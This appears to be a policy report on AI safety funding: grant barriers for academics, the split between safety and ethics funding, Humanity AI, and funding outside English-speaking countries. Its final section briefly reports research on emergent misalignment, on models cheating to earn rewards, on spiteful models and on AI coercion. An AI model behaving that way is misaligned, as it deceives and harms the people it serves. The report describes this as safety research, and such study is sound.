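Even when grantmakers read a proposal, limits on overhead can be an obstacle. Overhead, also called indirect costs, is a charge that universities usually add to research grants to help pay for buildings and administration. Granted AI, a commercial directory of grants, reports that Schmidt Sciences limits this charge to 10 percent in its 2026 call. For a project that needs $400,000 for salaries and equipment, a university that normally adds 50 percent would charge $200,000. If the limit applies to those direct costs, the university gets only $40,000 and has to find the other $160,000 elsewhere or do without. The funder gets more research for its money, but a dean may prefer that the professor apply for a government grant.

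University procedures also take time. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to staff about a Coefficient Giving program, tells applicants to contact the university's foundation office and submit an intake form before an internal deadline. Independent researchers can apply without these steps. The Alignment Project accepted applications for six weeks, from July 30 to September 10, when many academics are on holiday or preparing to teach.

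Short grant periods are another problem. Open Philanthropy expected projects in its 2025 call to last between six months and two years. A doctorate often takes four or five years, so a professor who takes on a student with a two-year grant has to find the rest of the student's funding later, and may reasonably choose a topic with steadier support. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), an earlier version of Open Philanthropy's call, noted that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques. But a funder that expects human-level AI within ten years has good reason to want results soon, and short grants let it change direction. Schmidt Sciences allows somewhat more time, offering up to $1 million for one to three years and larger sums for longer projects, according to Granted AI.

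Students also need publications to get jobs. Safety funders may most want to know whether a known method fails under pressure, or whether a worrying result holds up in a newer model. This work can be valuable but not novel enough to impress a conference reviewer, so a student who spends two years on it takes a risk that a salaried employee of a safety organization does not.

Funders have done more about computing costs. Schmidt Sciences arranged computing power from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models, and the Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for commercial models. This lets academics run experiments that their departments couldn't afford. But researchers with access to a commercial model can usually only send it questions and read the answers, which is little help if they need to examine its internal workings.

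### New research or a new label?

Not all of the 740 or so unsuccessful applications to the Alignment Project were for neglected safety projects. A researcher who already works on the reliability of machine learning can add a paragraph about alignment and apply with the same project. The grant may then pay for work that would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy probably attracted some proposals like this too, since it urged people to submit even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.

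The Alignment Project's two stages give a better idea of the unmet demand. AISI rejected about 700 applications at the first stage, after a quick assessment, and another 41 after several weeks of work on full proposals. Those 41 had passed the first stage but were then rejected, either on their merits or because the money ran out. At the program's average award, funding all 41 would have cost up to £18 million. Coefficient Giving could easily afford that, but nobody outside AISI knows how many of the 41 were worth funding. The 700 probably included good projects too, especially ones that were badly explained.

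An applicant can build on existing work without just relabeling it. The Stanford physicists had developed their training method before they received their grant. The Alignment Project is paying them to test it at a larger scale and see whether it can steer models toward safer behavior, work they might not otherwise have done. A funder should therefore care less about whether the method is new than about what the applicant would do without the money.

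Asking applicants to address a threat model helps funders identify existing research relabeled as safety work, but it also penalizes outsiders who have good ideas and don't know the field's vocabulary. Discussions with the Alignment Project's research sponsors are a better test. After four weeks, an economist who lacked only the vocabulary should have a sharper proposal, while someone who wanted money for unchanged research will probably still propose the same project.

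### Measuring the effect of ties

Public grant lists could show how far open calls reach beyond the network. Researchers would check whether each winner, before applying, had received grants from Coefficient Giving, SFF or LTFF, participated in programs such as MATS, worked at a safety organization, or written papers with people who had worked at one. Two people would code each history independently, without knowing which program had made the award. The study could then compare winners of open calls with people funded through nominations or regranting.

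Counts of insiders and outsiders would have to record how each tie began. Surya Ganguli, one of the Stanford physicists, had received money in Open Philanthropy's earlier open call. Counting him as an insider would make his case look like evidence that outsiders can't get in, even though an open call brought him into the field.

A comparison of winners can't show whether ties improve an applicant's chances, because it leaves out everyone who was rejected. AISI has the records needed to include them. Suppose 200 of its 800 applicants had earlier ties and 30 of them won grants, as did 30 of the other 600. The acceptance rates would be 15 and 5 percent. Reviewers might have favored people they knew, or people with experience in the field might have written better proposals. Reviewers who couldn't see the names could score the same applications. If the gap largely disappeared among applications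 with equal scores, the second explanation would be more likely.

AISI could learn more from its next academic program by offering a research sponsor to a random half of the newcomers before the first decision. If the sponsored half did much better than the other half, many of the earlier rejections were probably due to a lack of guidance rather than of good ideas.

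## Research on present harms and AI ethics

Many researchers outside the AI safety network study harms that AI systems already cause, such as hiring software that treats women unfairly or facial recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. Most of the funders described so far give little support to this field, usually called AI ethics. Its researchers often see that as neglect, while people in AI safety more often see it as a sensible division of labor in which other donors pay for work on present harms.

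### How a definition can rule out a project

If a funder scores every proposal by how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or humans losing control of AI, then an audit that would stop a bank's software from wrongly refusing loans to 1,000 people a year scores close to zero. It would still score close to zero if it helped 100,000 people for the same money, because the funder isn't counting refused loans. The funder has deliberately deprioritized the whole cause, so the team proposing the audit can't get over the funding bar just by improving its project, as ordinary applicants can. It would also have to show that the audit makes a catastrophe less likely.

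In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple account in which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts as AI safety, which would include the loan audit. They argue, however, that AI safety researchers and organizations often think and talk in ways that conflict with this account. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also favor a broad definition, partly because it could bring more people and money into the field. But a broader definition would not change what existing funders want, so a donor who cares about catastrophes would still give the loan audit the same score.

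Some projects count as both AI ethics and AI safety research. For example, an employer might screen job applications with a language model that writes out its reasoning before each decision. The reasoning never mentions ethnicity, yet the model rejects some ethnic groups more often than others with similar qualifications. Researchers want to develop an audit that shows whether the model relies on ethnicity anyway. An ethics funder would see this as a test for discrimination, while a safety funder would see it as a test of whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it makes decisions. That matters for safety if people hope to catch a dangerous model by reading its reasoning.

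A team studying both bias and misleading written reasoning by AI models could apply to a safety funder and an ethics funder, but each might think the other should pay. Reviewers who know both topics might also be hard to find. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) that safety researchers do almost all the work on misleading written reasoning but little on bias.

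### Gebru's criticism and the usual reply

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-wrote a well-known study showing that commercial software was worse at classifying the gender of darker-skinned women. In 2022 she criticized existential-risk philanthropy in a *Wired* essay, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cite her essay for what they call the distraction argument, which holds that a focus on unlikely but enormous disasters draws money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalized people. On this view, those people have to wait for justice until a speculative future risk has been dealt with.

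AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, made a similar complaint in a September 2025 position paper. Its examples of how funders allocate resources included the UK's Alignment Project and the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. Safety research does have generous backers, but these examples don't show that ethics research would have received the money otherwise. Good Ventures also supports global health and farm animal welfare, so if it stopped funding AI safety, it would be more likely to move the money to those causes than to studies of biased software.

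The distraction argument is stronger for public money, talent and attention. The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* reproduces the opening of a 2023 editorial in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems, and that the UK had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. They thought a purely technical research agenda could deal with neither present nor future dangers. The timing of the cuts fits the distraction argument, but companies also cut staff to save money, and the editorial offers no data to separate the two explanations.

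Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe how AI safety attracts talent in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They begin with an imaginary student who is interested in the ethics of technology, joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence and ends up working on AI safety. They say many real careers follow roughly this path. They studied online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and conclude that these activities sustain a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, whose members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations. They also credit the FTX Future Fund with strengthening this community. However, they chose not to study the AI ethics community in depth, so they can't say how many students it lost this way or how many would otherwise have joined it.

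Governments have not ignored present harms. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that AI ethics has been unusually successful for a new field at attracting policymakers' attention, and that government documents on AI strategy very commonly include long sections on ethics. These sections don't provide funding, but they make it harder to argue that existential risk has crowded ethics out of the policy debate.

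Defenders of existential-risk philanthropy usually reply that present harms are easier to see, so other donors are more likely to pay for work on them, while few people would support research on disasters that have never happened. This answers Gebru only if those other donors exist and give enough.

### Two bodies of research

Several researchers have tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that didn't belong, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

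The study also examined co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper, and reports that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within a group. The share was lower for specialists, at 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. Authors with work in both fields probably explain the difference. They make up 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network, although a single keyword from the other field is enough to put someone in this mixed group.

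Roytburg and Miller also consider the links between the two fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between them. This is weak evidence of a divide, since the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A few prolific people hold most research networks together, whatever the subject. There is better evidence in how few safety researchers could reach an ethics researcher within five steps. Only 16.9 percent of such pairs could, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. The fields are divided, but much less completely than the 83 percent figure suggests.

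Ethics researchers wrote about as many of the conference papers in the sample as safety researchers did, without comparable help from the large AI safety donors. Their funding must have come from elsewhere, most likely universities, governments and companies. But paper counts are only a rough guide to funding, because two of the three specialist conferences in the sample mainly publish ethics research and many safety organizations publish outside conferences. Papers also differ in cost. Interviews with warehouse workers may need only a researcher's time and travel, while an experiment on a large model may need hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing power.

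Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They took the ethics papers from two conferences and most of the safety papers from the websites of selected organizations and researchers, including Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research. One of the two sorted every paper by the risks it addressed and the remedies it proposed, using only its title and abstract.

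AI safety and AI ethics researchers both worry about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. They often study the same problem for different reasons. For example, when a system is used on data that differ from its training data, safety researchers mostly ask whether it will perform worse, while ethics researchers ask whether it will become less fair. Their methods differ more. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Ethics researchers also pay much more attention to working conditions and the environment.

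Safety and ethics papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because the language of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers. That may reflect shared interests, but AI writing tools may also be making all abstracts sound the same. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not examine funding, and they leave open whether funding encourages the two sides to attack each other.

Their earlier review covered 383 safety papers found by November 2023. Most dealt with practical faults in current systems, and the largest group was about noisy or unusual data. Only a few discussed existential risk. The search terms may have skewed this result because they included "robust", which is common in ordinary machine learning papers. Still, many people who describe their work as AI safety are not working on extinction risk. Schmidt Sciences, one of the funders on Manifund's list, was the review's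 main funder, so at least one AI safety funder has paid for an argument that the field should define itself more broadly.

### Humanity AI

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that pledged $500 million over five years, is the clearest test of whether other donors fund work on present harms. The coalition announced the pledge on October 14, 2025 (Omidyar Network, *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society*, 2025). Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation lead it, and the other members include the Ford, Mellon, Packard, Mozilla, Doris Duke, Lumina and Kapor foundations (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). These are mostly old, broad philanthropies with little connection to effective altruism.

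The foundations' $500 million is for work on democracy, education, culture, labor and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing AI developers' control over the technology. This aim extends beyond research on present harms but also excludes some of that research. A project to protect musicians' incomes would fit well, while a new statistical measure of fairness might not.

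Coalition members will grant some of the $500 million together and some on their own with advice from the group, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. For example, MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announces grants that support the coalition's goals but come from MacArthur alone. Granted AI reports that these include $2 million each for the Brookings Institution and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

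The first joint grants came in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for TechEquity, which wants to hold the technology industry accountable for its economic effects. It also lists $3 million for AI Civics, which Data & Society, a research institute, will lead. AI Civics will begin with discussions in public libraries about how communities could have a say over AI. Other grants will help journalists report on AI and help colleges decide how to use it.

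Less than half of this money had a named recipient at the time. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells grant-finding software, puts the total at $18.1 million and says that $10 million of it was set aside for an open call in the summer. That leaves $8.1 million, including the $3 million for AI Civics. Griffin counts 12 further grants of $500,000, but the remaining $5.1 million would pay for only about ten. He saw no sign of an open competition for these grants. If he is right, an applicant the funder didn't know had as little chance of getting into the first round as with most AI safety funders.

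### How the sums compare

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. The AI safety funders on Manifund's list gave more than five times that amount in 2025 and expect to give about 18 times that amount in 2026. However, the figures measure different things.

| Pool | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders on Manifund's list | about $1.85B | 2026 | Expected AI safety grants, some of them counted twice |
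| Humanity AI | $500M | Five years | A pledge that covers joint grants and members' own grants on five broad subjects |
| Humanity AI's first joint grants | $18.1M | May 2026 | $8.1M for named recipients and $10M for an open call |
| OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund | $50M, then another $50M | From September 2025 | Grants to community organizations, most of them unrestricted |

The comparison could be biased in either direction. MacArthur describes the coalition's money as new investment, but outsiders can't tell how much its members would have spent on similar projects anyway. A large share will go to education, culture and public discussion instead of research. But Humanity AI is only one source of funding. Its members and other foundations also fund separate work on technology and society, and public research agencies pay for studies of algorithmic bias that never appear in a list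 of AI philanthropy.

The last row shows how much depends on definitions. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American community organizations in December 2025, or about $195,000 each, followed by another $9.5 million. Manifund's table lists the foundation's 2025 giving as zero, presumably because Manifund considered these grants unrelated to AI safety. They are not clearly AI ethics funding either, because community groups can spend unrestricted money on rent or staff. A group that investigates OpenAI may also not want to depend on its foundation.

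The reply to Gebru is therefore half right. Other donors do support work on present harms, including some of the best-known foundations in the United States, but judging by the public figures, they give much less than AI safety donors do. Funders who define their cause as preventing catastrophe certainly give little to ethics research. It is much less clear that the field is short of money overall, because nobody has added up what universities, governments and companies spend on it.

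It also isn't clear how many good ethics projects go unfunded. Humanity AI has no equivalent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists of grants that a bigger budget would pay for.

Ethics researchers have one advantage over people in AI safety. If Ford turns down a proposal, Mellon or MacArthur may still fund it, and none of the three dominates the field as Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety. The coalition could weaken that advantage, because foundations that advise one another on grants may come to favor the same groups. A group they all overlook would then have fewer funders left to approach.

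### What falls between the two pools

Both AI ethics funders and safety funders could turn down a project like the audit of the hiring model. Katy Knight, president of Siegel Family Endowment, which belongs to Humanity AI, says in the endowment's *Who Controls AI?* that AI's future "isn't a technical problem to be solved by engineers" but a democratic challenge. An evaluator who agrees may prefer an organization that gives job applicants a voice to a team examining a model's internal workings. A safety funder would not object to the engineering, but would ask what the audit has to do with catastrophe.

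Roytburg and Miller describe a worry among some engineers that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to act on when training a model. As a remedy, Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Developers could then see whether fixing one problem made the other worse. But building a good benchmark takes months, and safety donors and ethics donors would each be paying for work that is half outside their mission.

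Research on harms that build up slowly may also have trouble getting funded. For example, AI systems might gradually weaken local news, trust in elections and workers' bargaining power until a society can no longer respond to a crisis. A funder concerned with sudden loss of control may find this too diffuse, while one concerned with people's lives today may find the eventual crisis too speculative. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether researchers could treat biased algorithms and future loss of control as points on one scale, since both reduce people's control over their lives. Humanity AI could fund the research on elections and work, but someone would still have to study how the harms combine.

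A few funders already support both AI safety and AI ethics research, including SFF, through its Fairness Track, and Schmidt Sciences. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day workshop in November 2023 that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. Two days are enough to find a shared problem, but a joint team would then need to pay both a machine learning engineer and a social scientist, probably for several years.

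Where researchers live also affects their chances of funding. Fast Company Middle East presents Humanity AI as a way to give ordinary Americans a say over AI, and the People-First AI Fund's first 208 grants all went to recipients in the United States. Some grants do reach further, such as Humanity AI's grant to the Pulitzer Center, which will support journalists around the world, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. But someone who studies how lending software treats borrowers in Nairobi can't count on getting any of the new American money for AI ethics.

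## Work outside the English-speaking countries

Few groups outside the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia receive AI safety funding. The number is hard to measure because grant lists rarely give a country and may name an American sponsor as the recipient when a foreign group does the work.

### Sorting one funder's grants by country

The 2025 list from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the easiest to sort because it covers a whole round and names both the group and the charity that receives its money. The table below counts a grant if either the group or the charity works mainly outside the four countries.

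| Region | Grants | Amount | Share of the round | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 8 | $2.01M | 5.9% | ACS Research, Simon Institute, SaferAI, OAISIS, Live Theory, Legal Safety Lab, FABRIC, Amplifying AI Safety |
| China | 0 | $0 | 0% | – |
| Rest of Asia | 2 | $418,000 | 1.2% | Singapore AI Safety Hub, ALTER (Israel) |
| Africa | 1 | $369,000 | 1.1% | ILINA (Kenya) |
| Latin America | 0 | $0 | 0% | – |

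The total is $2.8 million, or about 8 percent of the round. Including The Future Society and AI Standards Lab, which have American receiving charities but do much of their work on European rules, would raise the share to 10 percent. Some little-known recipients could also be in the wrong group. For instance, Medronho was due $564,000 through a US sponsor, and if its team works abroad, the share rises further, to nearly 12 percent. Sorting by receiving charity alone would remove Africa from the table, because ILINA's grant went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in California.

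Coefficient Giving gave more than ten times as much as SFF in 2025, but its public database is too incomplete for the same regional breakdown. Manifund notes that the database omits the very large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research. Those omissions could distort the regional shares more than any mistake in sorting the remaining grants.

Six grants that the funder made as Open Philanthropy to people or groups outside the four countries total about $3.5 million, and 86 percent of that money went to continental Europe. These six are not a representative sample, but Europe also received the largest share in SFF's list, with 72 percent of the money that went outside the four countries.

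### European groups and American money

A European politician may distrust advice on regulating American AI companies if it comes from an American-funded think tank. Coefficient Giving accepts this, and says that replacing one funder's money with another's is harder in policy work than in charities that deliver services. Astralis Foundation's *AI Governance Fund Lead*, an undated job advertisement from a European grantmaker, says that European capital "commands a premium" in this field. Astralis was recruiting someone to raise and spend such capital, so it had reason to emphasize its value.

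A limit on American funding could put a premium on European money. Suppose a Brussels think tank needs €900,000 a year and will take at most a third of its income from the United States. Even if American donors offer the full amount, it has to find €600,000 elsewhere. If it finds only €200,000, it can accept €100,000 from America and has to run on €300,000. Each additional European euro lets it accept another 50 cents of American money.

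Some European groups face fewer restrictions. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, received $1.46 million in general support over two years, according to the related grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research*. SFF recommended another $400,000 for it in 2025. SFF's money partly addresses the problem, since its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is Estonian.

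Technical research raises fewer political difficulties because accepting American money for it is less likely to draw parliamentary scrutiny. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Jena in Germany about $829,000 to develop a test of whether AI agents can work out the structure of organic molecules.

Some groups also turn down local funding. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, started with money from two philanthropic foundations. CFG says in *Our funding* that it won't take its primary funding from governments or companies, or any funding from political parties. This policy protects its independence but makes foundations especially important as funders.

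The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) has more public recognition than its fundraising appeals suggest. In *CV Segerie 2026*, Segerie (2026) describes leading a team of seven and starting an appeal for international limits on dangerous AI that 12 Nobel laureates endorsed. He also founded ML4Good, a training program that has received European Commission funding and run more than 20 times around the world. CeSIA teaches accredited courses at the École normale supérieure, France's most prestigious university for mathematics.

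In *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* (2025), CeSIA sought at least $150,000, and ideally $400,000, to turn its appeal into diplomatic agreements. With 30 days left, the proposal had raised nothing on Manifund's website. An earlier CeSIA project on Manifund already had $150,000 from elsewhere, but a reader who wanted to contribute through the site could not. He complained that the fundraiser had a high minimum, a short deadline and very little publicity.

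These appeals are weak evidence that CeSIA was short of money overall. Seven salaries of €60,000 would cost €420,000 a year, so it must have had other income. Even a good project can also fail to raise money if few donors see its page. The appeals do show that getting famous signatures doesn't guarantee funding for the next step.

Other European funding losses have little to do with location. FABRIC, a Czech group that runs camps for talented teenagers, received a $582,000 "exit grant" from Open Philanthropy to cover about a year of operations. In 2025, SFF recommended only $85,000 for the group, $75,000 of which depended on matching donations. High school outreach was on Todd's list of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding, so FABRIC would probably have lost its support even if it had been based in California.

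### New European donors

Europe's shortage of acceptable donors has eased considerably. When Astralis advertised for someone to lead its international AI governance fund, the fund had raised $5.8 million from five donors and supported 11 organizations. By August 2026, according to Manifund, Astralis had mobilized more than $60 million of the roughly $100 million it planned for all its work that year. Astralis has no dominant donor and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. A European think tank could therefore accept its grants without depending on Coefficient Giving or on the companies the think tank wants to regulate.

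In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers also committed €50 million to his GTR fund over three to seven years, or roughly €7–17 million a year. The fund has no geographic focus, but its grantees include KIRA Center and Safe AI Germany. Anyone can apply to GTR, whereas Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests. A young group in Warsaw might have many acceptable donors in principle but be able to approach only one without an introduction.

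Public money has grown too, though much of it goes to governments' own staff or to other problems. France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security in January 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Such an institute can employ researchers without funding any independent groups. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA have asked governments and foundations to describe their spending on AI safety and cybersecurity research, as a step toward coordinating it during France's 2026 presidency of the G7. The responses could reveal funding gaps, but collecting them doesn't add money.

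Some larger European initiatives mainly fund work on the social effects of AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes support for groups that protect people's rights and influence European policy. Current AI (2025), an initiative linked to that year's Paris AI summit, plans to widen access to data for areas such as health care and education. A European group concerned with losing control of advanced AI would have trouble fitting into either program.

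### Sending money across borders

US tax law makes foreign grants more work for a private foundation. The foundation can obtain an opinion that the recipient is equivalent to a US public charity, which requires examining the recipient's governing documents and finances. Otherwise it must take "expenditure responsibility", which involves investigating the group beforehand, signing an agreement on how it may use the money, collecting reports and telling the tax authorities about the grant. These checks add to the fixed costs that already count against small grants.

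An American fiscal sponsor makes this easier by overseeing the foreign project, usually for a percentage of the grant. But a founder has to find a sponsor and learn how the arrangement works. After receiving support through Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA's founder, Cecil Abungu, said he was new to the process and asked how to get the money to BERI.

The recipient's government can be a bigger obstacle. Indian nonprofits must register with the government or get its prior permission to accept foreign donations. China requires foreign nonprofits to register an office under an official sponsor or work with a Chinese partner on temporary projects. In 2024 Todd knew of promising opportunities in China that only Chinese citizens could support, so a larger budget at Coefficient Giving would not have helped them.

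American funders can still pay for contact with Chinese researchers. Open Philanthropy gave two grants totaling $1.17 million to the Safe AI Forum, a US charity. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior computer scientists and governance experts from several countries, including China, work together on AI risks. Counting grants by location would classify all of this money as American, although much of its value depends on people in other countries.

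The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, slightly more than it recommended for any group outside the English-speaking countries. Oxford-based expertise on China is useful to Western governments, but it can't replace an organization that Chinese officials know and trust. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, was not among SFF's 2025 recipients. It may not have applied, or may have preferred to avoid foreign money.

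These legal obstacles do not fully explain the small sums for other regions, since Open Philanthropy could evidently support large programs in Southeast Asia and Latin America when it found an organization it wanted to fund. The same grant list includes $3.3 million to Sinergia Animal for farm animal campaigns in those regions, and $212,510 to Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking group, for a website about AI risks.

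### Grantmakers who don't know the applicants

A funder in San Francisco can ask colleagues about an applicant from Berkeley, but it may know nobody who has worked with a policy researcher in Jakarta. It may also be unable to read the researcher's best work. Even Astralis, which specializes in international governance, wanted its new fund lead to make it less reliant on outside recommendations. It advertised for someone with senior contacts in European or Chinese AI policy and at least three years of experience in one of those fields.

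Translation solves only part of this problem. Open Philanthropy gave Tlön $653,072 to translate and distribute material on AI safety, other global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. Such translations help people who don't read English learn what funders care about, but they don't help grantmakers judge a policy paper in Portuguese or find out whether a ministry took it seriously.

ILINA has overcome this barrier better than most African groups. Open Philanthropy gave Abungu $294,000 for a research fellowship for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. ILINA also received $369,000 from SFF, with support from both the Main and Fairness Tracks, including $210,000 that had already arrived through quick grants. A commenter on Manifund backed ILINA because he knew Abungu's work and trusted him to choose worthwhile projects. Abungu's reputation helped ILINA raise money,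 but other Kenyan founders can't rely on it.

SFF's grant would cover stipends for about 30 of ILINA's junior research fellows, at $12,000 each, if it paid for nothing else. ILINA counts it as a success when participants join leading fellowships and AI governance organizations. Many of those are in Britain or the United States, so the program can produce excellent researchers without increasing the number of African organizations that apply for grants.

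### Are there too few promising applications?

Coefficient Giving attributes the lack of policy work in many important countries mainly to a shortage of promising applications. Founders in Africa say they need money before they apply, so that they can spend enough time on a project to produce an application that a large funder would consider promising.

The Manifund proposal *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance* says that the project's intellectual groundwork, technical training and policy contacts are largely in place, and that the main constraint is six months of living expenses for the founder. With that money, the founder would recruit advisers, choose between registering in Africa and finding an American or British sponsor, and submit at least two applications for $100,000 to $250,000 by December 2026. A large funder that considers only registered organizations with boards would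 not receive an application until the founder had got through this difficult early stage.

The Manifund proposal *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* asks for far less. The volunteer group needs $500 to keep operating, and $5,000 would pay for local workshops and unfinished learner projects. The small requests could mean that volunteers can do useful work cheaply, or that they have learned not to ask for salaries. The requests don't show that East Africa has a policy organization ready to spend $1 million.

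The founders' account is therefore compatible with Coefficient Giving's. Few mature organizations exist to apply, partly because few people can afford to build them. But founders naturally overestimate their own readiness, and a funder should not assume that every project it never hears about is a good one. It could give a newcomer a small grant based on a policy draft or a completed workshop, before requiring evidence that only an established group would have.

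Small grants are easier to find than they were. BlueDot Impact offers up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes, and up to $200,000 to start a new project, according to Manifund. AISEA's whole request would fit under the $20,000 limit. But some new funds exclude these founders. The $5 million Mercor AI Safety Fund, for example, requires applicants to be in the United States or the UK.

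British public money is more open to researchers abroad. The AI Security Institute created a Challenge Fund for researchers worldwide, with grants of up to £200,000. Its separate Alignment Project, which supports technical research, drew applicants from 42 countries but funded work in only eight. These programs suit researchers backed by an institution better than someone trying to start a policy group.

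Groups in Asia sometimes get funding from donors outside the usual AI safety network. Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* lists $110,000 in 2025 for AI Safety Asia under the heading "Information Ecosystems", so a search for grants labeled AI safety could easily miss it. SFF and Astralis Foundation both support Singapore's safety hub. Astralis also lists China and Singapore among its priorities, so the region now has at least one funder actively looking for groups there.

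Latin America has no comparable regional funder among the main AI safety donors. The Spanish-speaking observatory received $212,510 for two years, while Open Philanthropy gave Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, $580,236, also for two years. Good Ancestors may have had a stronger proposal or more staff. More money for existing Latin American organizations would help only a few people, because there are so few of them. Paying several capable founders for a year would better test whether the region lacks good projects or only the means to start them.

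## Suffering risks, cooperative AI and AI welfare

Suffering risks, cooperative AI and AI welfare are small research fields that have had specialized donors for years. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, has supported all three. Good Ventures, the largest donor, ruled out AI welfare in 2024, so these fields are close to a natural experiment on whether specialized donors can make up for its absence.

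### What the three fields study

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible future with suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that coined the term in 2016, thinks such a future would most likely involve advanced AI. Much of its research is about conflict between powerful AI systems, which might threaten each other with terrible harm and then carry out the threats.

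One of the research questions at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is whether certain kinds of training make AI models spiteful. Suppose two players always divide ten points between them. A player who wants a high score and a player who wants to beat the opponent will behave identically, because every point one side gains is a point the other loses. Now suppose a player can choose either six points for each side, or five for itself and none for the opponent. The first player will take the six points, while the second will take the five to finish ahead. A model trained only on games of the first kind could learn either player's goal. In its review of 2025, CLR described its work on this question as unpublished.

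Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, people and organizations can work together when their interests differ. The skills that help AI systems cooperate can also do harm, because a system that can credibly promise to keep an agreement can probably also make a credible threat. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, has a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation to find practical ways to measure how good AI systems are at coercion.

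AI welfare researchers study whether AI systems can be harmed or benefited, and what people should do if so. To test whether a language model's reports about itself are accurate, researchers could alter its internal state in a known way and check whether its reports change to match. Even a perfect match would not show that the model feels anything, so other researchers study what could make an experience good or bad for an AI system.

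### Why a funder focused on extinction may hold back

Donors' values are part of the explanation. Donors who expect humanity's future to be very good will think extinction would be an enormous loss, while those who are less optimistic may care more about preventing the worst futures, including some in which humanity survives. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as one reason to support its work.

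The arguments for s-risk research also tend to have more steps. Research on threats between AI systems, for example, will prevent suffering only if the systems become powerful enough to make such threats, they are likely to come into conflict, today's research applies to them, and their developers use it. If a funder gives each of these four steps a 50 percent chance, the research has about a 6 percent chance of mattering. A project with two steps has a 25 percent chance, so to match it, the s-risk project would have to do four times as much good if it succeeded. Its supporters can easily claim that it would, since the possible suffering is so vast, but nobody can check that estimate.

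Some work by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is useful even to funders who reject this argument. CLR contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it malicious more generally. It also led work on inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to behave that way once the instruction is removed. CLR says Anthropic later found that this helped against models that cheat to earn rewards.

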